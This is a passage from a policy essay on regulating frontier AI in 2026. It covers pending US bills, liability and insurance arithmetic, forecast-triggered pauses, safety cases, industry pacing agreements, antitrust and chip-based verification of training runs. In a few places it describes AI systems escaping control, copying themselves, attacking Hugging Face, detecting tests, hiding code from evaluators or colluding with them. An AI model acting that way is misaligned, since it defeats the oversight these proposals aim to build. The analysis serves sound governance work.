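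The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its timing. The power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months later. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, 18 months would bring as much progress on well-specified tasks as three years once did. The present Congress also ends in early January 2027. Any bill it has not passed lapses then, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs.

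California could act sooner. In November, a report commissioned by its governor recommended giving the state power to cap AI self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Governor-Elect Xavier Becerra promised to work on the proposal with the legislature from January.

An order to stop a model works only if someone can switch the model off. Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a narrower bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. Developers cannot control downloaded copies in this way, so a strict version of the rule might amount to a ban on releasing the weights of the most powerful models.

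### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has been circulating its own bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the confidential draft, which Politico obtained in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

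These limits are similar to the FRONTIER Act's, but the procedure is weaker. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that officials would have to show a court that the risk was imminent, and that evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

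In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today, and that it showed Anthropic's business interests winning out over its safety concerns. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June.

Anthropic understandably wants a judge involved, because officials had switched off two of its models on doubtful legal grounds. But an attack might begin before a hearing ended. The FRONTIER Act's temporary orders seem to address both worries better, because officials could act at once but would soon have to defend their actions.

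### Who would examine the models

Regulators may not have enough people who understand frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for federal regulation, warned that a required review before release is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up with new models. An understaffed agency delays safe and dangerous models alike if developers need its approval, but lets both through if developers can release unless officials object.

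*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the July bill for creating its chief regulator in a single line of the definitions and then allowing 180 days to write the main rules.

The usual reply is to let private specialists do the technical work. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, which favours this approach, argued in a statement published by Capitol Releases that fixed rules can't keep up with AI but that competing verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" can. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, compared verification under an earlier draft to an independent crash test, which examines the car itself, whereas an audit might check only whether the manufacturer had followed its own procedures.

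But developers would hire these verifiers. Anthropic's draft forbids payments that depend on the result, but a verifier who wants Alder's business next year still has a reason to be lenient. The July FRONTIER Act would have the government license verifiers and publish a yearly report on their independence. However, PolicyRisk notes that the Act would also protect verifiers from most lawsuits over the harms they assess, allowing suits only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. That would make them much less accountable for outcomes than Freedman hopes.

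The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. The SAFE AI Act takes this approach. Officials who work inside a company for years may come to see things as it does, but the company doesn't choose or pay them. In the meantime, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

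Large companies can also benefit from regulation that their smaller rivals can't afford. The FRONTIER Act's three levels reasonably address this, because a small developer would face only the lightest duties. But they leave a gap that will grow as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the slowest of the earlier estimates, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in a year by one that takes about 0.7 × 10^26, which the law wouldn't cover at all. The July version would let the regulator raise the thresholds, but its summary mentions no power to lower them.

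### Making developers pay for harm

A liability law leaves the decision with the developer but changes what it stands to lose. Suppose Alder expects to earn $2 billion from releasing Larch, and there is a 1% chance that the release will lead to a cyberattack that does $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so Alder would do better to hold Larch back if it had to pay for all the damage.

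But if Alder is worth only $100 billion, it can't lose more than that. Its own expected loss is then $1 billion, and releasing Larch looks profitable again. Alder also has too little reason to take precautions. Suppose that safeguards costing $1.2 billion would cut the chance of the attack to 0.1%. They would prevent $4.5 billion of expected damage but save Alder only $0.9 billion, so it would not buy them.

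Compulsory insurance could correct this. If Alder had to insure against the full $500 billion before release, a fair premium would be $5 billion without the safeguards and $0.5 billion with them. Alder would buy the safeguards, pay the smaller premium and still make $0.3 billion.

Developers would have difficulty finding anyone to sell them the policy, since no insurer could easily pay out $500 billion and several are already wary of covering AI. American nuclear law offers a partial model. Reactor operators must buy private insurance and then share the cost of a larger accident among themselves, up to a limit. A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to watch one another's precautions, but victims or taxpayers would still bear the cost of any damage above the limit. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, has proposed instead that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could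 easily have been far worse. The company would then still have enough money to pay for the risk it had taken.

Liability can also prevent a release that would do more good than harm, because Alder would pay for all the damage but receive only part of the benefit. If customers gained $4 billion more from Larch than they paid for it, the total benefit would be $6 billion, against $5 billion of expected damage. Alder would still hold Larch back if it were fully liable.

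Alder's incentive to release a model also depends on the legal standard. Under strict liability, Alder pays for harm even if it was careful, whereas under a duty of care it pays only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. A duty of care therefore gives it more reason to release a model once it has taken those precautions. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care in a draft last September. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That description fits the attack on Hugging Face well, but whether it would cover a criminal who deliberately used Larch to attack a hospital is less clear.

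Lawmakers have found liability harder to agree on than disclosure. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how state bills moved towards transparency and away from liability, partly because of the controversy over California's failed SB 1047. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harm would give a developer's other duties consequences. It adds that the blueprint it examined included liability only as a principle, without a workable standard.

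### Stopping a release when the forecast worsens

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes regulating AI based on the estimated probability of a disaster if work continues as planned. This would allow earlier action than legal damages, which come after a disaster, or tests, which find a dangerous ability only once a model has it.

An outside body or government agency would run several AI forecasting models on secure computers. The models could read every frontier developer's code, training records and research notes, but could send out only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. If the forecast probability of a disaster passed a set threshold, the developer would have to pause, and human auditors would investigate. The developer could resume once the forecast probability of a disaster if it resumed had stayed low enough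 for a fixed period.

Each forecast needs a precise condition, outcome, deadline and place, and must specify what part the model played. Here is how the scheme might work for Larch's successor, Larch 2, with invented numbers:

1. The regulator asks how likely it is that, if Alder releases Larch 2 on March 1 without checking customers' identities, the model will contribute substantially to a cyberattack that does at least $50 billion of damage worldwide within a year. The threshold for a pause is 1%.
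2. In January the median evaluator says 0.5%. In February new research notes show that Larch 2 can break into hospital systems without help, and the median rises to 3%.
3. Alder has to postpone the release and pause further frontier development while auditors investigate.
4. Alder adds identity checks and gives hospitals early access so that they can repair their systems. The evaluators put the risk of a release on these terms at 0.7%. After it has stayed below 1% for 30 days, Alder releases Larch 2, two months late.

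The pause lowered the risk of an attack by 2.3 percentage points. If an attack would do $50 billion of damage, that reduction is worth $1.15 billion. If each month of delay cost Alder and its customers $400 million, the pause cost $800 million in total, so it was worthwhile. It would not have been worthwhile if an attack would do less than about $35 billion of damage.

Abaluck leaves the right threshold for later work, but thinks that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would clearly call for immediate action and that even a modest risk could justify a shutdown.

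The arithmetic is useful only if the forecasts are good. In a set of forecasting tests, the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the median member of the public, but still less accurate than superforecasters. The evaluators would have inside information, which might make them as accurate as superforecasters. Abaluck wants to test this by having them predict more frequent events, such as release dates, scores on coming tests and minor security incidents, and comparing the results with those of superforecasters and prediction markets. Until the evaluators match superforecasters, human forecasts would supplement theirs.

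Accurate forecasts on those questions would still be only limited evidence that forecasters can predict disasters, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor gave against forecasts of extinction. A pause also makes a forecast harder to check, because nobody learns what the prevented release would have done. Forecasts might be more reliable for showing that a risk has risen sharply than for estimating its exact size, so a regulator could reasonably investigate a sixfold rise in a month, whatever the threshold.

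Abaluck proposes heavy fines, loss of permission to train or deploy models, and criminal charges for developers who hide records from evaluators. AI systems might also hide code or make deals with an evaluator. Using several evaluators from different sources, and not telling developers which ones, would make this harder, though Abaluck concedes that it is unlikely to prevent all concealment by the models.

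### Making the case for safety

Celeste Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's Republican sponsor, wants companies to show that "they've done their homework before those systems go into wide use", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). A demanding way to do this is a safety case, in which the developer makes a specific claim about safety, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

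Alder might claim that releasing Larch to the public will not lead to a major cyberattack. It can't argue that Larch lacks the ability to help with one, so it has to argue that its safeguards will work. It must show that Larch refuses harmful requests, that filters catch most of what gets past the refusals, and that staff close a suspicious account before its owner can do much harm. A reviewer then looks for the weakest claim. If Alder tested the filters only in English, for example, it has no evidence that they stop an attacker who writes in Russian.

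This deals with part of the problem of weak tests, because when a test finds no danger, Alder also has to show that it would have found the danger if it were there. That is especially hard for a model that can detect that it is being tested, and some models might never pass.

A safety case can still be wrong. OpenAI's rested on the false assumption that its agent could not reach the live internet. In 2006 a British air force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though the Nimrod had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated for the government, found that the people preparing it had missed serious dangers because they assumed that an aircraft with a long record of flying must be safe. AI developers could easily make the same mistake with a model that has behaved well inside the company for months.

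The reviewer therefore needs enough expertise and independence to reject a persuasive document. The reviewer would probably be a private verifier under the July FRONTIER Act and a government evaluator under the SAFE AI Act. At present, reviewers are mostly the developer's own staff. Asking a second team to look for flaws in the case might help more than asking the first team to reread it.

### Restricting models or preparing for them

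Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly where errors are dangerous, object to relying on restrictions at all. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that governments should concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand misuse and recover from it. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies, they argue, is hard to enforce and makes society more fragile, because everyone then depends on those companies and is exposed to the same weaknesses in their models. Hospitals with secure software and good backups are safer against every attacker, including one using a model that no American regulator controls.

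A related worry is that restricting open-weight models could mean losing their benefits. In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter against limiting them. Mike Masnick reported on Techdirt that OpenAI and Google signed it after some hesitation and that Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not. To Masnick, the signatories seemed to recognise that holding such models back would do more damage to the wider AI field. Nvidia too has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it sells chips to the people who run these models.

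Resilience works best where defenders can find and repair a weakness before attackers use it, as they often can with software. It is harder to prepare for an engineered virus, because nobody can make a vaccine against it before knowing what it is. Resilience also takes time to build, and restricting a model's release can help provide that time until the restriction is no longer needed. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, for example, gave defenders a head start on repairs. A regulator could write this purpose into the terms of a delay. For instance, it could require Alder to give hospitals free access to Larch while everyone else waits, and end the delay once the hospitals have fixed the most serious flaws.

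## Agreements among companies and among countries to hold back

An American regulator could delay Larch but not a similar model that a Chinese company gives away, and Alder's promise to wait does not bind Rowan. Companies and governments have therefore started to discuss holding back together. By early December 2026, six American companies had promised outside audits, and the US had taken steps towards an AI incident hotline with China. Nobody had agreed on a limit to how capable a model may become.

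To work, an agreement must cover everyone who could gain by defecting. Its limit must be clear enough that the parties can agree on whether someone has crossed it. They also need a way to detect breaches. The penalty for a breach must outweigh the gain, and it must be larger when breaches are harder to detect. If Alder gains 3 by secretly breaking a promise to stop training, and Rowan has a one-in-ten chance of finding out, the penalty must be above 30.

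### Open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory paused in response, and Musk launched an AI company, xAI, that year.

The letter called for a verifiable pause that included all the main developers, and called on governments to impose one if the companies refused. But it gave no way to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4", and OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size secret. No government acted on the request. Sam Altman also said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-4's successor, so a pause would mostly have held back rivals trying to catch up.

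Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models were too weak to deceive people or attack computers, so studying those dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. This is a reasonable point about research, but governments could have used the six-month pause proposed in March 2023 to hire experts and write rules. Anthropic, which released its first Claude model that month, also had a commercial reason to keep going.

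In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks) until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. Over 100,000 people signed, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. The statement didn't specify who would judge whether scientists agreed or how to detect a company breaking the ban.

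The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that over 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories, including Amodei, signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Critics objected that the industry could stop the work itself. That objection is weak if each company would stop only when its rivals did.

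### Proposals from company leaders

In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He considered the strongest argument for continuing quickly to be that people will need powerful, trustworthy AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI.

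Amodei published his plan days later. Two things had changed his mind: AI was speeding up the development of its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the whole internet. The plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as some banks do for government supervisors. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
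2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use it to improve alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" and instead proposes a law with speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The embedded evaluators would help detect violations, and the law could set a penalty, but the plan still lacks an agreed limit.

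*Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) described the companies' agreement on slowing down as rare, but noted that other forces were still pushing for speed. One of them was the White House. On September 29 President Trump signed an agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the heads of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly about safety standards.

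Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties and does not limit AI capability. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

### A limit on perplexity

In *Perplexity and intelligence*, published on November 22, Pachocki then suggested thresholds that developers would promise not to cross until researchers could better understand and monitor AI. One such advance might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring (reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble), which is becoming less reliable.

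The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and perplexity measures how well it predicts text it has not seen. The model gives a probability, p, to each piece of text that actually comes next. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, so lower is better. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) and other sources reported OpenAI's scores, which the table converts into the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text.

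| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right next piece |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Models that began to solve open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

A limit on perplexity, a single number that developers already record, would be easier to enforce than a promise to be careful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing power.

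But companies can't yet compare their scores. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces than OpenAI's, which lowers their score per piece. Suppose two equally good models read the same line of code, and each has a total loss of 12. If one splits the line into 12 pieces and the other into 16, they score 1.00 and 0.75. Auditors could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters and testing every model on the same secret text, instead of on each company's own private code as happens now.

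Perplexity measures only pretraining, which is a harder problem to fix. On December 4 Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own curve and warned that a cap on pretraining alone would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. In his example, reported in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, because OpenAI trained o1 further after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set in 2023 just beyond GPT-4 would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

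Pachocki anticipated part of this by proposing limits that also use "other measurements". Nobody knows what those measurements should be, or which abilities will appear at which score. That uncertainty matters because people in the climate experiments cooperated much less when they did not know where the danger began.

| Proposal | Who it covers | Clear limit? | Detection | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
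| 2023 pause letter | All laboratories, in principle | Partly | None | None, unless governments act |
| 2025 superintelligence statement | Everyone, in principle | No | None | None |
| White House accord | Six American companies | No | Outside auditors | Reputation |
| Pachocki's common limits | Developers that join | Possibly, with a shared measure | Companies' own scores, so far | Not settled |
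| Amodei's plan | Democracies first, then others | Not yet | Embedded evaluators | Left to legislation |

### Competition law

AI companies that agree to slow down may be breaking the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids American competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Customers who prove a breach can claim three times their losses. A concern for safety may not be a defence. Supporters of an AI slowdown argue that competition is dangerous, and the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978. An engineers' society had banned competitive bidding, claiming that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court struck down the ban and held that competitors could not justify such a rule by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

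Amodei wrote that coordinating the pace of AI development would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for one. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers quote both men in a suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the claim that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers. The plaintiffs must prove that the companies made an agreement, and public support for an idea is weak evidence of one, particularly since the companies kept releasing models. Even a weak case, though, can make the companies' lawyers wary of further talks between them.

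The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" because officials suspected the leading companies of trying to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths to AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over an exemption suggests. The question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection.

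Companies can probably share test methods and incident reports without violating antitrust law, but agreeing on release dates or a ceiling for capability is much riskier. If Congress set the ceiling, companies could obey it without making an agreement with one another, and elected officials would decide how much competition to give up.

### Deciding in advance how to respond

Companies could also agree on what to do after something goes wrong. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that developers' policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. Each company spends too little on preparing for a joint response because it must pay for standby staff and give up some freedom of action, while everyone shares the benefit.

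Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and companies and agencies would file plans stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Suppose the scenario is that a model has copied itself onto outside servers. Alder's plan might be to suspend its model, Larch, within an hour and send the model's technical details to cloud companies. If the cloud companies plan to wait for a government order, and no agency has filed a plan to give one, the registry would reveal the gap before an emergency. A company might also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act.

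Fields such as nuclear safety and public health have similar arrangements, but they developed them over decades and have clearer categories of accident. AI companies may also resist, because a written trigger limits their freedom to bargain with regulators and rivals. The registry would not stop anyone from building a dangerous model. But companies may be able to start it before they agree on a limit, because they can describe what they would do in a disaster even if they disagree about how likely one is.

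### What governments say they want

Britain plans to seek the broadest agreement among countries, a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026) that Prime Minister Andy Burnham would pursue the compact during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. Burnham warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction.

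The G20 includes the US, China and the European Union, so the compact could cover nearly every country with a frontier developer. But the G20 decides by consensus and its declarations are not binding. "Human control" could also mean as little as the weekly sample checks in Utah's prescribing pilot. Disclosure of incidents is the most promising part of the compact, because it requires little trust and would help countries detect danger.

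China has moved towards stricter AI laws and stronger warnings about AI. *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (ifeng, November 2026) reports that the country's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of a system. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay published that month in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It added that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (LessWrong, November 2026).

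The essay is evidence that Chinese officials can discuss the danger openly, but it does not commit China to accept inspections or limits. A government that is behind in AI also has a strategic reason to want the leader to slow down. China could be acting on both this motive and real concern about the danger. One test of that concern would be whether it offered a substantial concession, such as access to its own data centres.

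The US has more to lose by stopping, and its policy has mixed competition with caution. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that the country's 2025 action plan described a race for global dominance, but describes its policy as more cautious since. Fortune (2026) reports that in May Trump cancelled a signing ceremony for an order on voluntary model reviews, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. In September, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps towards the incident hotline. A hotline can stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI for an attack by the other, but it depends on each country choosing to report incidents.

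### Four designs for a treaty

A binding treaty could take several forms.

| Design | What it forbids | How countries detect a breach | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on computing power | Training runs above a set size | Chip records and inspections | Loss of chips, sanctions or force |
| Conditional pause | Going on after an agreed warning sign | Shared tests and incident reports | The other side resumes too |
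| Mutual inspection | Whatever the parties have promised | Inspectors inside laboratories and data centres | Exposure, then retaliation |
| Threatened sabotage | Any project a rival fears | Spying | A cyberattack or military strike |

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a strict cap on AI training that would ban runs above 10^24 operations and require supervision of those between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would start at about a twentieth of the usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute, so developers would have to stop training models like today's frontier systems, though people could keep using existing ones.

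A conditional pause would require countries to give up less now. The US and China might agree to stop training for six months if evaluators in either country found that a model could copy itself and resist being shut down. Each could sign while believing that evaluators would never find such a model. If evaluators did report one, the two countries would have to agree on whether the finding was correct, just when the country with the most advanced model would have the strongest reason to deny it.

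Mutual inspection extends Amodei's idea of using evaluators to foreign rivals. But an inspector who can see enough to confirm that a rival is keeping its promise may also see enough to steal its model. Inspectors from neutral countries, or sealed equipment that both sides helped build, would reduce this risk.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which needs no treaty. If a country saw that a rival was close to gaining overwhelming power through AI, it would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. Because each country would expect this, neither would try to gain such power. The penalty for going too far is severe, but how far is too far depends on what a nervous rival imagines. A government might attack a harmless project or learn of a dangerous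 one too late, and a country that was attacked might respond with war.

### How inspectors could check a training run

Most proposals for verification rely on the fact that frontier training needs an enormous number of specialised chips. Yonadav Shavit set out a scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). With some additions, it would work roughly like this:

1. Chip factories report every advanced chip they make, and owners report where it goes. Inspectors visit to confirm that the chips are there.
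2. Governments look for undeclared data centres using satellite images and electricity records. A site with 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips needs roughly 70 megawatts, about as much as 50,000 American homes.
3. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights at that moment. The fingerprint does not reveal the weights.
4. The developer keeps a record of the training run. Inspectors choose chips at random, and the developer must show which part of the record produced each fingerprint. Inspectors rerun a few short stretches to check that the record is genuine.
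5. Inspectors add up the operations and compare the total with the limit.

Inspectors would need to examine only a small sample of chips. If a site has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 for a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of those 1,000. Small secret sites would matter little at first because large runs would take them too long. In practice, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 50,000 H100s would complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two months, while 100 would take nearly 80 years.

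The scheme works only if inspectors know where the chips are and the chips keep accurate records even when their owners want to cheat. It could miss smuggled chips, and older chips might need new software or outside monitoring equipment. It is also better at detecting large pretraining runs than other ways of making AI more capable. Reinforcement learning, for example, looks similar to serving customers because the model spends much of its time producing answers. A company could also comply with a training cap while using thousands of copies of an existing model to find better training methods. To catch that, inspectors would have to examine what the models were working on, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

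### Models that the agreement leaves out

Even perfect verification would not restrain developers outside the agreement. If Alder and Rowan hold back but a third company publishes a model almost as good as Larch, customers and criminals can use that model instead, so any agreement can be effective for only a limited time.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that the outsiders are less than a year behind. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026) reports that Amazon's new open-weight model passed 65% of the tasks in a coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests. According to the software company Druva, the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B scored 9 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the newer GLM-5.2, also open-weight, scored 51 while using about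 a tenth as many parameters at a time. These scores don't translate directly into months of lag, and a model that passes a coding test may still be worse at long, difficult work. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, so an agreement among American companies would leave out the most important substitutes.

How long a lead lasts depends on whether the followers can advance alone. Suppose the signatories stop today and the best outsider is nine months behind. If it keeps its present speed, it catches up in nine months. If half its speed came from copying the leaders' methods and answers, it takes 18 months. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind", that a lack of computing power holds them back, and that they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in US export controls. Anthropic competes with them, so it has an interest in tighter controls. *America First* goes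 further: it treats the US as the only country able to produce a frontier model and examines whether it could slow down without a deal with China.

Falling costs will bring in more outsiders. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of given ability falls three- to sixfold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold. Together, these trends cut the cost of training such a model by a factor of 4.5 to 9 a year. A model that costs $500 million to train today would cost between $0.7 million and $5.5 million in three years, which many universities and some criminal groups could afford.

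The same trend weakens a fixed cap. After three years, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to between 5 × 10^23 and 4 × 10^24 to keep blocking the same abilities. At the lower figure, someone could do the forbidden training in three months with about 150 H100s, which would be easy to hide in an ordinary office building. The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would therefore restrict some AI research as well as training. That might slow the trend, but a ban on research is harder to enforce than one on data centres.

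A treaty could also forbid releasing the weights of models above a certain level of ability, but it could not recall models that people had already downloaded, and those will become cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues add that an older model is a poor substitute in contests such as cyberattack and defence, where people need the best one. An agreement to withhold the newest models could therefore reduce some dangers, but armies and criminals would have the strongest reasons to break it.

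### Could such an agreement work?

Supporters can point out that very few parties need to agree at first. There are about five frontier developers, nearly all advanced chips come from a few factories, and leaders at two of the main companies have asked for limits. Governments could enforce a limit by withholding chips, and the US has shown that it can take a model off the world market in an evening. The agreement also doesn't have to last for decades, since Amodei hopes for one of only a year or two.

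They also argue that an agreement would spread power more widely than a race. Pachocki fears a world in which a few people with a large computer can do work that once took thousands of experts. Without limits, the winner of the race may be in that position. With outside evaluators and a public limit, everyone else would at least know how close a company was.

Opponents reply that the US and China are best able to enforce a treaty but also have the most to gain by breaking it. Each could punish the other only through measures that might also hurt itself, such as a trade war or sabotage. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief that restricting chips can control AI at all. If the treaty's limit is hard to measure, a country that wants to leave can always find evidence that the other side cheated.

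Opponents fear that an agreement to hold back could itself concentrate power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial rivalry is dangerous, but objects to letting the head of the leading company decide the pace. A limit that holds every developer at its current level preserves the leader's position, and if it covers only releases, it lets a few companies keep the best models for themselves. An international body able to inspect every large data centre would also have great power that governments could abuse.

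These objections are strongest against a private pact or a permanent ban. A one- or two-year limit in American law, with government evaluators and rules on internal use, would avoid the antitrust problem and give elected officials the final say. It would still lack a good measure of capability, and it would work only if foreign developers could not catch up before it expired. If they are nine months behind and can keep advancing without the leaders' help, a two-year limit would leave them ahead for its last 15 months. The US would then need either a deal with China or a shorter limit.
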